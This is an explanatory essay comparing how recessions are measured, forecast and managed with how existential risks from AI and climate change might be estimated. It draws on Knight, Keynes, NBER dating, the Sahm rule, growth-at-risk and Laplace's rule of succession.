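# Can existential crises such as AI and climate change be measured and managed like economic downturns?

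## How does an existential crisis differ from an economic downturn?

A recession, or economic downturn, is a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Governments track recessions with monthly statistics, compare each one with earlier ones and respond with familiar tools, chiefly lower interest rates and public spending. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe falls between the two. It is a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible, and forecasting studies often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. The Black Death probably came close to that threshold, and Europe recovered even though about a third of its people died.

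An existential crisis differs from an economic downturn in that no recovery follows. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made this difference the subject of a lecture in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He pointed out that economists study financial crises, floods and wars, and that in all of these output falls and then rebounds, a pattern so familiar that it goes unstated.

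People often call climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) existential crises. The possible effects of climate change range from poorer harvests to the collapse of societies, and those of AI range from a small change in productivity to, on the most pessimistic view, human extinction. Only the worst outcomes are existential in the strict sense, and researchers disagree about whether climate change could cause one.

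Measuring an existential crisis can mean detecting that it is under way, estimating the probability that it will happen, or valuing the loss if it does. Economists detect recessions with some delay and can roughly estimate their cost, but they forecast them badly. Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. Thermometers detect global warming very well, but a temperature record does not show how likely warming is to destroy a civilisation or the value of what would be lost. For AI, researchers have not even agreed on what measurement would show that a catastrophe had begun.

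### Risk, uncertainty and the outcomes nobody listed

The usual terms for whether a probability can be measured come from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. Risk requires a group of similar cases whose spread of outcomes is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. Econlib's *Knight's Life* gives car accidents and house fires as examples. An insurer can't tell whose house will burn, but with a hundred thousand policies it has a good idea how many will. Knight's "uncertainty" applies when nobody can assemble such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual.

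Knight qualified this distinction, and for existential risk his qualifications matter more than the distinction itself. He argued that if someone can calculate the odds of a one-off event, it makes no difference that it will happen only once, though he thought this was very rare in business. He also doubted that an intelligent person would ever treat a single gamble as wholly isolated, since other gambles will come along. He allowed one exception, a decision that puts the person's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction is the same exception at the scale of a species, because there are no later gambles to average it against.

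Some of his remedies fail in the same way. The main one was to pool cases, which he called consolidation. Another was to spread a loss, because it is better for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one person to lose a hundred thousand. Neither helps when everyone loses everything at once. Better prediction and what he called "control of the future" are still available, and control here means making the event less likely.

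In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) held that roulette is not uncertain in the relevant sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is moderately so. He considered the prospect of a European war uncertain, along with the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Keynes thought people still have to act despite this ignorance, so they behave as if they had properly weighted and summed the advantages and disadvantages. This also describes much of today's policy on catastrophic risk fairly well.

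Keynes's list of uncertainties also included the rate of interest twenty years ahead, so not everything in economics is measurable. In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, Spitz and Desbiey use the chance of a recession in the next five years as an example of uncertainty rather than risk, because people know what a recession is but cannot reliably estimate its likelihood. Recessions are therefore only partly measurable, and the question is how much less measurable existential crises are.

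An existential crisis differs even more from an economic downturn if people cannot list its possible outcomes. The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, call this condition radical uncertainty. Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, distinguishes between rare draws from a known distribution and events that nobody had imagined, and he thinks crises mostly come from the second kind. King and Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, give Covid-19 as an example. Pandemics were likely, but nobody could have attached a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019.

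The example is a little convenient, because almost any event becomes unforecastable if described in enough detail. "A serious pandemic within twenty years" was easier to forecast, with SARS, H1N1, MERS and Ebola all on record. How specifically an event is described partly determines whether it has a usable probability. Still, the general point holds for technologies whose abilities are still changing. Specialists in decision-making use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for any situation in which the probabilities, the right model or even the list of possible outcomes is unknown or disputed.

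Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid. Kay quotes him from a 1976 book: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." Kay replies by imagining Churchill, asked who will win the war, answering "Britain, with probability 0.7". This does not refute Friedman, because anyone can produce a number if pressed, and Knight himself accepted that in a single case people turn an opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. The source of the number still matters. A probability of 0.7 implies the same bet whether it comes from a mortality table or a hunch. Further cases can correct the table, but there will be no further cases to correct a hunch about extinction.

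### Base rates, hazard rates and fat tails

A base rate is how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases. Spitz and Desbiey report that between 1980 and 2024 the United States averaged nine weather and climate disasters a year that cost a billion dollars or more. Nine would be a poor guess for next year, because the average for 2020–24 was 23, which implies only about seven a year over the previous forty years. The older cases are no longer comparable, even if part of the rise comes from more property in exposed areas rather than from worse weather.

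A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. It suits events that can happen only once. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the odds of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future at 1 in 6 over the coming century. This figure is Ord's judgement, not an observed frequency. If the danger were the same every year, the hazard rate would be about 0.18%, or roughly 1 in 550, which gives a five in six chance of surviving all hundred years.

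A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger. Human height has a thin tail, since the tallest of a million men is perhaps a fifth taller than the average man. Disaster losses would have a fat tail if a disaster costing more than $1 billion struck once in ten years, one above $10 billion once in a hundred years and one above $100 billion once in a thousand. Disasters ten times as costly would be ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of losses would add about the same amount to the average yearly loss. The average would then depend on how large disasters can get, and short records contain almost no evidence about that.

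### Four conditions that downturns meet

Recessions are manageable, to the extent that they are, because they recur, their losses can be measured in the same unit, those losses stay within a known range, and economies recover, which gives people time to learn. Climate change and AI each fail to meet some of these conditions, but not the same ones.

Economic downturns recur, but no industrial civilisation has heated its own atmosphere before. But warming does its damage largely through heatwaves, floods, storms and failed harvests, which do recur and leave records. Physics also partly provides the way to calculate that Knight required for a unique case, because scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide causes without having observed an earlier case. For AI, no accepted theory connects a system's properties to the chance that it escapes human control, and there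 is no set of comparable technologies from which to estimate that chance.

A recession's damage can be measured in money, though only crudely. Closed factories and empty shops show up as lost output, but much of what unemployment does to people does not. Some climate damage is as easy to value in money, but valuing deaths, submerged islands and lost species requires contested assumptions. The worst AI outcomes can't be valued by the compensation people would need, because nobody would survive to receive it. Economists instead ask what people would pay for a small reduction in the risk, which is useful to know but doesn't measure the loss itself.

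The Great Depression marks the bad end of the known range for recessions, but climate change has no such reference point. Spitz and Desbiey cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, on tipping points that threaten irreversible damage to the biosphere. Greater warming does bring greater harm for the world as a whole, whereas AI could turn out to be either beneficial or harmful. Leigh's lecture describes a 2025 model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which the possible futures range from explosive growth to human extinction. Recession forecasters do not have to allow for a comparable benefit.

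Economies recover from recessions, so a government that handles one badly can learn from it and do better in the next. Climate change also allows some time to learn, because warming builds over decades and governments can adjust policy as measurements come in, but a correction made after a tipping point comes too late for whatever has tipped. With AI, developers and governments can learn from early failures if these are small and visible, much as central banks learned from past recessions, but not if the first serious failure allows no recovery. Specialists disagree about which is more likely, and many of their disputes over policy stem from this disagreement.

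Spitz and Desbiey classify both climate change and AI as cases of deep uncertainty. They include climate change because people interpret it in incompatible ways, as an existential threat, an economic burden, or a symptom of consumer capitalism. But people can disagree about what warming means while agreeing about the temperature. Grouping the two hides the practical difference that climate researchers have a physical model and a long data record, while AI researchers have neither.

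### A recession and an extinction in one formula

Leigh's lecture puts the contrast into the standard framework of welfare economics. Society's welfare W is the sum of everyone's wellbeing over time, with later years counting for less:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

The integral runs from now into the indefinite future. Consumption at time t is c_t, u converts consumption into wellbeing (economists say utility), and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how fast later years lose weight. E denotes an expected value, an average over possible futures. The unusual part is the survival term S_t, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t for a while and leaves S_t at 1, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes everything after that date from the integral.

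Suppose, for illustration, that each normal year is worth one unit of wellbeing and the discount rate is 2%. The whole future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. A recession that reduces wellbeing by 5% for two years loses about a tenth of a unit, while extinction tomorrow loses all 50, about five hundred times as much. At a discount rate of 1%, the loss from the recession is still about a tenth of a unit, but the loss from extinction doubles to 100. Economists who disagree about the discount rate can therefore still agree on the loss from a recession, but not on the loss from extinction.

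The hazard rate enters the same sum through S_t, whose expected value today is the probability that humanity still exists at time t. A constant hazard of 0.18% a year lowers the sum from 50 units to about 46, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In the years before any catastrophe, output and employment look the same with or without the hazard, which is one reason the monthly data that work for recessions are of so little use here.

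An on-off switch is too simple for some existential catastrophes. A permanent collapse, or a tyranny that never ended, would leave people alive, so S_t would stay at 1 while c_t stayed low for good. Leigh puts catastrophes that permanently rule out recovery in the same category as extinction, but in his formula they would have to appear through consumption, as would most expected climate damage. In his lecture, he lists catastrophic climate change among the dangers of the twentieth century, then uses superintelligent AI and bioterrorism as case studies, the two dangers for which a switch is easiest to justify.

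### Extinction as a line on a chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr, plots American GDP per head (the value of the country's output divided by its population) from 1870 to 2024. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, but the article gives their own views, not the bank's. GDP per head grew by about 1.9% a year, which compounds to roughly an eighteenfold rise. Two world wars and the Great Depression did not permanently change that trend.

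From 2024, the chart splits into four paths to 2050. One continues the old trend. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, leaving Americans a few thousand dollars per person better off by 2050. Wynne and Derr think this path is more reasonable than the extremes. The other two show the "singularity", the idea that AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy beyond prediction. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes one as shooting up vertically and the other as collapsing to zero with the label "extinction".

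The chart spread widely and annoyed some people. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objected that neither extreme line rests on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. He is right, although Wynne and Derr had called both lines hypothetical and written that little empirical evidence supports putting much weight on either. But a century and a half of GDP figures would look the same whether the danger from AI were negligible or large, so they can inform a guess about the 0.3 points and have no bearing on the purple line to zero.

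GDP per head is also an odd measure to plot in this case. If everyone dies, output and population are both zero, so GDP per head is undefined. A plague that killed half the population but spared the factories might well raise it. The chart also stops in 2050, whereas in Leigh's formula, with a discount rate of 2%, about three-fifths of the loss from an extinction tomorrow would come after that date. Still, the chart shows quite effectively that extinction would end output permanently, unlike the temporary fall during the Depression.

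### The AI risk that economists do know how to handle

AI could also cause an ordinary recession if technology companies reverse their enormous spending on data centres. Duncan Weldon, in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), calls this "a far more traditional risk", one of overvaluation and concentration. He says it now worries investors more than the possibility that AI will work too badly or too well, which they feared earlier.

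Economists can compare AI investment with many past cases. Weldon reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, compared with peaks of 2% to 5% in earlier build-outs of general-purpose technology. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School finds the comparison less reassuring. He estimates that AI investment will average about 2.8% of GDP over the build-out, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, while American railway investment peaked at around 2.4%. Bivens, in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, thinks that technology spending looks modest by historical standards but that the stock market does look like a bubble. Researchers could use the historical accounts to work out why these readings conflict, but they can't settle a dispute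 about extinction that way.

Institutions have taken up the question as part of their normal work. Mint's *The world’s top economists are sounding the alarm on AI* reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in summer 2026 that a reversal could tip some economies into recession. In SIFMA's *Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty*, a survey by a trade body for American securities firms, economists ranked a correction in AI investment as the largest downside risk to growth.

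Economists can be unsure about a possible downturn even when they have familiar tools for studying it. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with fellow economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, admits he is surprisingly unsure whether AI is a bubble. Bernstein thinks it probably is. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, he compares industry revenue of just under $300 billion with the $2 trillion to $3 trillion he thinks would justify the investment. Furman puts the boom's contribution to American growth at six or seven tenths of a percentage point and notes that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions. He fears that firms might use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent. That would be a bad recession with a slow recovery, and economists already collect data on every quantity in the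 argument.

The two AI risks need not rise and fall together. The investment bust that Weldon describes would be most likely if AI disappointed the people paying for it, whereas the extinction scenario requires AI to become extremely capable. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks a recession is possible whether AI disappoints or succeeds, since a wildly successful AI could destroy jobs and so cut consumer spending. A fall in AI share prices could therefore signal a recession and, if it slowed the technology down, modestly reduce the risk of extinction.

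## How are recessions measured and managed, and how well does it work?

Economists have been recording recessions for about a century, so they can discuss an AI investment bust in familiar terms. The American record comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation that published its first dates in 1929. The US government does not publish its own list of dates. Since 1978, an NBER committee has dated each recession from the month when economic activity peaked to the month when it reached its low point, or trough.

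### How a committee dates a recession

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the six monthly series that the committee mainly looks at. Two count jobs, one from employers' payrolls and one from a survey of households. The others are personal income without government transfers, consumer spending, sales by manufacturers and traders, and industrial production. The committee doesn't use a formula to combine them, but it has put most weight on income and payrolls in recent decades, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*.

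The members then judge how deep the decline was, how widely it spread and how long it lasted. A decline has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. They used this flexibility most in 2020, when activity peaked in February and reached its trough in April. The decline lasted only two months, and the definition requires more than a few, but the committee still called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread. The monthly job counts cover the days around the 12th, so the March figures missed the collapse later that month. The members turned instead to weekly claims for unemployment benefit, to which they normally give little weight.

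News reports often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. That rule would have missed the 2001 recession, and it would count two trivial declines in a row as a recession. It also relies on GDP alone, whereas the committee gives equal weight to GDP and gross domestic income, which measures the same total by adding up what people and firms earn. In 2001 and in 2007–09, the two measures differed enough to matter.

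This care delays the committee's announcements. For the six recessions since 1980, it announced the peak four to twelve months after it happened, and the trough eight to twenty-one months after. For three of the six, the committee announced the start of the recession in or after the month of its trough. For example, it announced the July 1990 peak in April 1991, one month after the trough. In return, it has never had to change a date it has announced.

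The dates also show whether the economy is growing or shrinking, not how well people are doing. The recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising until October of that year, and NBER notes that payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014. Someone who lost a job in 2008 and was still looking for one in 2012 had spent most of that time in an official expansion.

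### Signals in real time

Governments can't wait a year to find out that they are in a recession, so economists have looked for quicker signals. Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), proposed one of the best known in 2019. *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares the average unemployment rate over three months with the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. A rise of half a percentage point or more signals the start of a recession. If the lowest average was 3.6%, the signal comes when the average reaches 4.1%. When the rule works, it is because unemployment that has risen by half a point has usually kept rising.

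In past data the rule matched all seven American recessions from 1970 to 2009, and it then detected the 2020 recession. In July 2024 it reached 0.53, which was almost certainly a false alarm. By August 2026 the NBER still listed February 2020 as the latest peak, and its committee has never taken more than a year to announce one. A common explanation is that unemployment had risen partly because more people, many of them recent immigrants, were looking for work, whereas in most recessions it rises because firms lay people off. Seven recessions are a small sample for learning to distinguish these two causes.

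The reading approached the trigger again in late 2025. Sahm reports a reading of 0.43 that November, after a government shutdown interrupted the household survey and left the previous month without a figure. The reading fell to 0.27 by February 2026. A companion series that uses revised data, Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, was at zero in September. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported that in mid-November none of four common gauges pointed to a recession.

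Three weeks later, the evidence was less clear. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reported that the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November and that employers had announced 71% more job cuts than in October. But new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest since 1969, and unemployment was 4%. Ben Ayers, an economist at the insurer Nationwide, thought the claims consistently indicated few layoffs, even allowing for a holiday week that had pushed them down. Even in a well-measured economy, people can usually tell which number mattered only later, after the data have been revised.

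Bond markets offer another signal. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) described one that appeared on 22 March 2019, when the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below the yield on three-month bills. Recessions have generally followed such inversions, though after very different delays. One began within a year of this inversion, but it was caused by a pandemic that bond traders could not have known about in March 2019, so the episode is weak evidence that the indicator works.

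### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk estimates how low economic growth could plausibly fall, given the state of financial markets. Economists at central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use it to track the risk of a downturn before one appears in the job figures.

They start with past data on financial conditions, such as borrowing costs, share prices and market volatility, and pair each observation with the economy's growth over the following year. An ordinary regression would draw a line through the middle of these points. A quantile regression can draw a line with 5% of the outcomes below it and 95% above. Putting today's financial conditions into that line gives the growth rate g* that satisfies

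P(growth over the next year < g*, given financial conditions today) = 5%

Using American data, Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone found in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019) that when financial conditions tighten, the bottom of the distribution of possible economic growth falls a long way while the top hardly moves. A forecast of average growth can therefore look much the same even when the risk of a slump has risen sharply.

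In April 2025, after new American tariffs had shaken markets, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) estimated a 5% chance that global growth over the next year would fall below 0.4%. Six months earlier, that threshold had been nearly a percentage point higher. Markets then recovered, and in October 2025 the IMF put the threshold at 0.5%. This was still only around the 30th percentile of its historical values, so the IMF judged the risk higher than usual.

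A 5% threshold is hard to check because, if the model is right, growth should fall below it only about once in twenty years. Over forty independent years, a correct model would produce about two breaches. If the true chance were 10% a year, twice what the model implies, the probability of two breaches or fewer would still be about 22%. Economists partly address this by pooling many countries, but a global crisis hits many countries at once, so pooling adds fewer independent cases than it seems to. Growth-at-risk also marks only where the worst 5% of outcomes begins, so two economies can have the same threshold even if one faces a far deeper fall beyond it.

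### The forecasting record

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries, 29 of them advanced economies, between 1992 and 2014. The private-sector forecasts are averages from Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey, and the rest are from the IMF. The paper counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. It then checks what the forecasters had expected at four dates, beginning in April of the year before.

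| Date of the private-sector forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

The IMF did no better, foreseeing six recessions at the earliest date. Forecasters noticed trouble, since they lowered their forecasts faster before recessions than at other times, but they didn't lower them nearly enough.

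Five out of 153 slightly overstates how badly forecasters did. Each forecast is a single number for expected growth, and someone who believes the chance of a recession has doubled from 12% to 24% will usually still expect the economy to grow. A forecaster can therefore be right about the danger and still be counted in the table as having missed the recession. This is a weaker defence of later forecasts. In April of the recession year itself, the consensus still expected growth in 69 of the 153 cases, and in October, with most of the year over, it still did in 35.

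The 2008 crisis is the clearest example of forecasters failing to predict recessions. VoxEU's *There will be growth in the spring*, a column by Hites Ahir and Prakash Loungani, counted 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009, none of which the consensus forecast had predicted by September of the previous year. Once the scale of the crisis was known, forecasters predicted eight recessions for 2010, of which three happened. They then missed most of the recessions in 2011 and 2012. Officials with privileged information did no better. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the damage from risky American mortgages seemed "likely to be contained".

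Loungani is an author of both studies and of an earlier one with similar data, *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002). It reported that in April of the year before, forecasters had failed to predict 70 of 72 recessions. These results are therefore not fully independent. But Bloomberg News describes a separate count by Andrew Brigden of the consultancy Fathom, who found that the IMF had predicted four of 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the previous year. Those four were in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

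Economists disagree about why this happens. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late and the shocks that cause recessions are unexpected. They may lack the incentive to predict recessions, because a false alarm is embarrassing, while a missed recession is a mistake most other forecasters make too. Or they may cling to their earlier views. An and colleagues tested the first explanation by looking at booms, which forecasters should not be embarrassed to predict, and found that forecasters underestimated those too, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year. That is consistent with models that always pull growth back towards normal. Incentives alone are also unlikely to explain the errors, because private firms and the IMF answer to different people but make nearly identical mistakes.

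Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan report that forecasts for 26 industrial countries had an average error of about 0.3 percentage points when made at the start of a recovery year, compared with almost 2 points at the start of a recession year. Predicting recoveries took only modest skill, because most recessions in those countries had lasted under a year. A forecaster who always expected growth to return was usually right, but was badly wrong in cases like the British recession of 1991–92, which continued into a second year.

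Recent forecasts have instead been too pessimistic. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average, but none came. Londono and Ma (2026), in *Downside and Upside Economic Uncertainty*, note that many forecasts for 2025 predicted a slowdown because of trade and geopolitical tensions, but growth stayed solid and reached an annual rate of 3.8% in the second quarter. Forecasters may have become more willing to predict bad news since 2008, but these two cases don't suggest they have become better at predicting when it will come.

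### Managing recessions that nobody foresaw

Governments manage recessions reasonably well in spite of this record, mainly because their most useful instruments need no forecast.

Automatic stabilisers also take effect without a parliament voting or a committee declaring a recession. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and receive unemployment benefit, so their spending falls by less than their earnings and shops keep more of their staff. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012), by Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl, estimated the effect by running household data through the tax and benefit rules of the United States and 19 European Union countries. When unemployment rises, it estimated, these systems absorb about 47% of the lost income in the EU and 34% in the United States. The calculation applies the rules as written, so it doesn't account for people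 who never claim the benefits they are entitled to.

A central bank can cut interest rates after a downturn has started, but it has to notice the downturn first. Lower rates make borrowing cheaper, which encourages firms to invest and households to buy houses and cars. Most of the effect comes over the following year or two. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 5.25% in September 2007 to almost zero in December 2008. It had made most of those cuts before the NBER announced, on 1 December 2008, that a recession had begun. With little left to cut, the Federal Reserve began buying bonds on a huge scale to bring down longer-term rates.

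Governments can also deliberately spend more or cut taxes, if they can borrow the money. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that countries with large deficits may have less room for this kind of stimulus, because investors could push up their borrowing costs just as the economy weakens. A government can lose this option over a decade of borrowing without noticing, because it needs the option only in a slump.

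Deposit insurance prevents bank runs by guaranteeing that the government will repay depositors if their bank fails. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time, so it can't repay everybody at once. Without insurance, depositors who fear that others will withdraw their money have good reason to withdraw first, and the resulting run can bring down a sound bank. More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The guarantee came into force in 1934, and nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance was not the only reason for the drop, because many of the weakest banks had already failed and the government had closed every bank in March 1933 and reopened only those it considered sound. Still, runs by small depositors largely disappeared in the United States.

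A guarantee also makes depositors careless about where they put their money, so regulators require banks to hold capital, the owners' stake that takes the first losses. If a bank lends $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders, it can lose $8 before its debts exceed its assets. With only $3 from shareholders, a $4 loss would make it insolvent. Capital can absorb losses up to its size whether they come from bad mortgages, a war or a fraud, so regulators don't have to predict the cause.

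It is harder to decide how large the buffer should be, and regulators use stress tests to help. A stress test checks whether an institution would survive a specified bad scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. In spring 2009 American regulators gave the 19 largest banking groups a scenario of deep recession and falling house prices, estimated that they would lose about $600 billion, and told ten of them to raise another $75 billion of capital. Most of it came from private investors, who had been unwilling to put money into banks whose losses they couldn't estimate. The test probably helped to end the panic, though it is hard to separate its effect from that of the Treasury's promise to supply any capital the banks failed to raise. The scenario was too mild in one respect, since it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and it actually averaged 9.3%.

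Stress tests are now routine. Zaobao's Chinese-language report *IMF警告全球金融风险升高 AI市场调整与网络攻击成隐忧* describes one that the IMF published in October 2026, in which a slowdown in AI and weakness in bond markets set off a recession. Banks' buffers held up well overall, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended the test with weak capital, up from 18% a year earlier. In response, regulators can ask those banks to hold more capital without first settling whether AI is a bubble.

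### What do recessions cost?

If management works, one can ask how much more of it would be worth having. The American economist Robert Lucas gave a famously small answer, first in 1987 and again in his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Macroeconomic Priorities*. He compared a person whose consumption grows steadily with one whose consumption has the same average but fluctuates around the trend, as American consumption does. He then asked by what fraction λ the second person's consumption would have to rise, every year, to make the two equally well off. The answer is approximately

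λ ≈ ½ · γ · σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend, as a proportion of that trend, and σ² is the variance. Risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly people dislike fluctuations. When γ is 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so each 1% of extra consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich a person is. Fluctuations that leave average consumption unchanged then lower average wellbeing by half the variance, because a bad year reduces wellbeing slightly more than an equally good year raises it. λ must be large enough to make up that loss.

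For the United States between 1947 and 2001, Lucas used a standard deviation of 3.2%. Half the variance is therefore 0.032²/2, or about 0.05%. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would pay roughly $26 a year to eliminate the fluctuations permanently. Lucas concluded that economists could do far more good by improving long-run growth and taxation than by smoothing recessions any further.

Raising γ barely changes this conclusion. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 4, and at 4 the cost is still only 0.2%. The more serious objections concern differences that the formula hides by averaging.

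Recessions hurt some people much more than others. Athreya (2026), the research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes the harm to bad things happening to huge numbers of people, with 7 to 8 million additional job losses in a typical recent recession. Suppose a recession lowers total consumption by 2%. If everyone loses 2%, the harm is small. If one person in twenty loses 40% and the rest lose nothing, the total is the same, but the loss of wellbeing is about a quarter greater when γ is 1 and nearly three times as great when γ is 4. Insurance and savings reduce the difference, though people who lose their jobs often have little of either.

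Lucas also assumed that smoothing leaves average consumption unchanged, so a government that prevents slumps must also give up booms. Milton Friedman instead compared the economy to a string stretched along a ceiling, which recessions pluck downwards and which then springs back. If he was right, preventing a slump raises average consumption without giving up a boom. Slumps that cut consumption by 3% in two years out of every ten lower the average by 0.6%, which is twelve times Lucas's figure, even without counting people's dislike of fluctuations. The slow recovery after 2009 doesn't fit Friedman's picture perfectly either, since American output never returned to its earlier trend, but that makes the loss even larger.

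Finally, the post-war data come from an economy that already had deposit insurance, unemployment benefits and an active central bank. Lucas knew this and claimed only that *further* smoothing would be worth little. His 0.05% therefore doesn't measure the value of the protection already in place, and it is a mistake to quote it as the cost of recessions in general. Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009) adds depressions and wars to the calculation. In his model, people would give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, but only about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. Both numbers depend on his assumptions about risk aversion, but the ratio between them suggests that most of the value of managing the economy comes from preventing rare collapses.

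### Had economists solved the problem of depressions?

In the same 2003 address, Lucas said that macroeconomics' "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and that it had been for decades. Five years later, the world had its worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

Taken literally, his claim held up, at least for the United States. US output fell by about 4% and unemployment peaked at 10%, whereas in the Great Depression output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25%. By the NBER's dates, the decline lasted 18 months, compared with 43 months for the one that began in August 1929. Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi, in *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End* (2010), estimated that without the government's response American GDP in 2010 would have been about 11.5% lower. Their statistical model was built on calmer years, so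 the exact figure deserves little trust, but few economists doubt that the response prevented a much worse downturn.

"Solved" still seems the wrong word. Deposit insurance had dealt with bank runs, but the panic of 2008 was a run that took place largely outside insured banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, investors pulled their money out of money market funds, which people treated like bank accounts, although no insurance covered them. The Treasury had to invent a guarantee for the funds within days, and Congress voted down the $700 billion rescue of the financial system before passing it. Officials had the right theory of runs and more than seventy years of experience with the remedy, but they had no list of the places where a run could start, and the long calm had given them little reason to draw one up. Many banks' risk models were based on data from decades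 in which American house prices had never fallen across the whole country.

Greece is a harder case for Lucas. Its output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, a depression. Because it used the euro, it could not set its own interest rates, and once lenders lost confidence, its government had to cut spending and raise taxes during the slump. Economists understood what was happening and knew what a country with its own currency and good credit would have done.

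## What can be inferred when the event has never happened?

Forecasters miss most recessions, but because recessions happen, researchers can count the missed forecasts and look for the causes. Nobody can do this for a nuclear war between great powers, a global catastrophe caused by AI or human extinction, which have never happened. Their absence is still some evidence about how likely they are, since a danger that struck every few years would probably have struck by now. But this evidence is much weaker when the record is short or the future will not resemble the past.

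### Two formulas for an empty record

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate. Suppose an event has an unknown but constant chance p of happening each year, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The chance of n clear years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so each clear year makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging p over what remains plausible gives

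P(event next year) = 1/(n + 2)

Statisticians also calculate an upper bound. They look for the value of p at which n clear years would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long records this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30 patients.

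Great powers have gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year, with an upper bound of 3.6% (3.7% by the shortcut). People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years without a global catastrophe. The same rule gives a chance of 1/6, or about 17%, for the next year, with an upper bound of 53%.

The 17% isn't based on anything learned about AI, so the rule would give the same figure for any product launched in 2022. If the yearly danger were above 53%, four years without the event would have been unlikely. This doesn't mean that a danger of 53% is likely.

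### When did the record start?

Someone has to decide when the clear years began, and for AI this choice matters more than anything else in the calculation.

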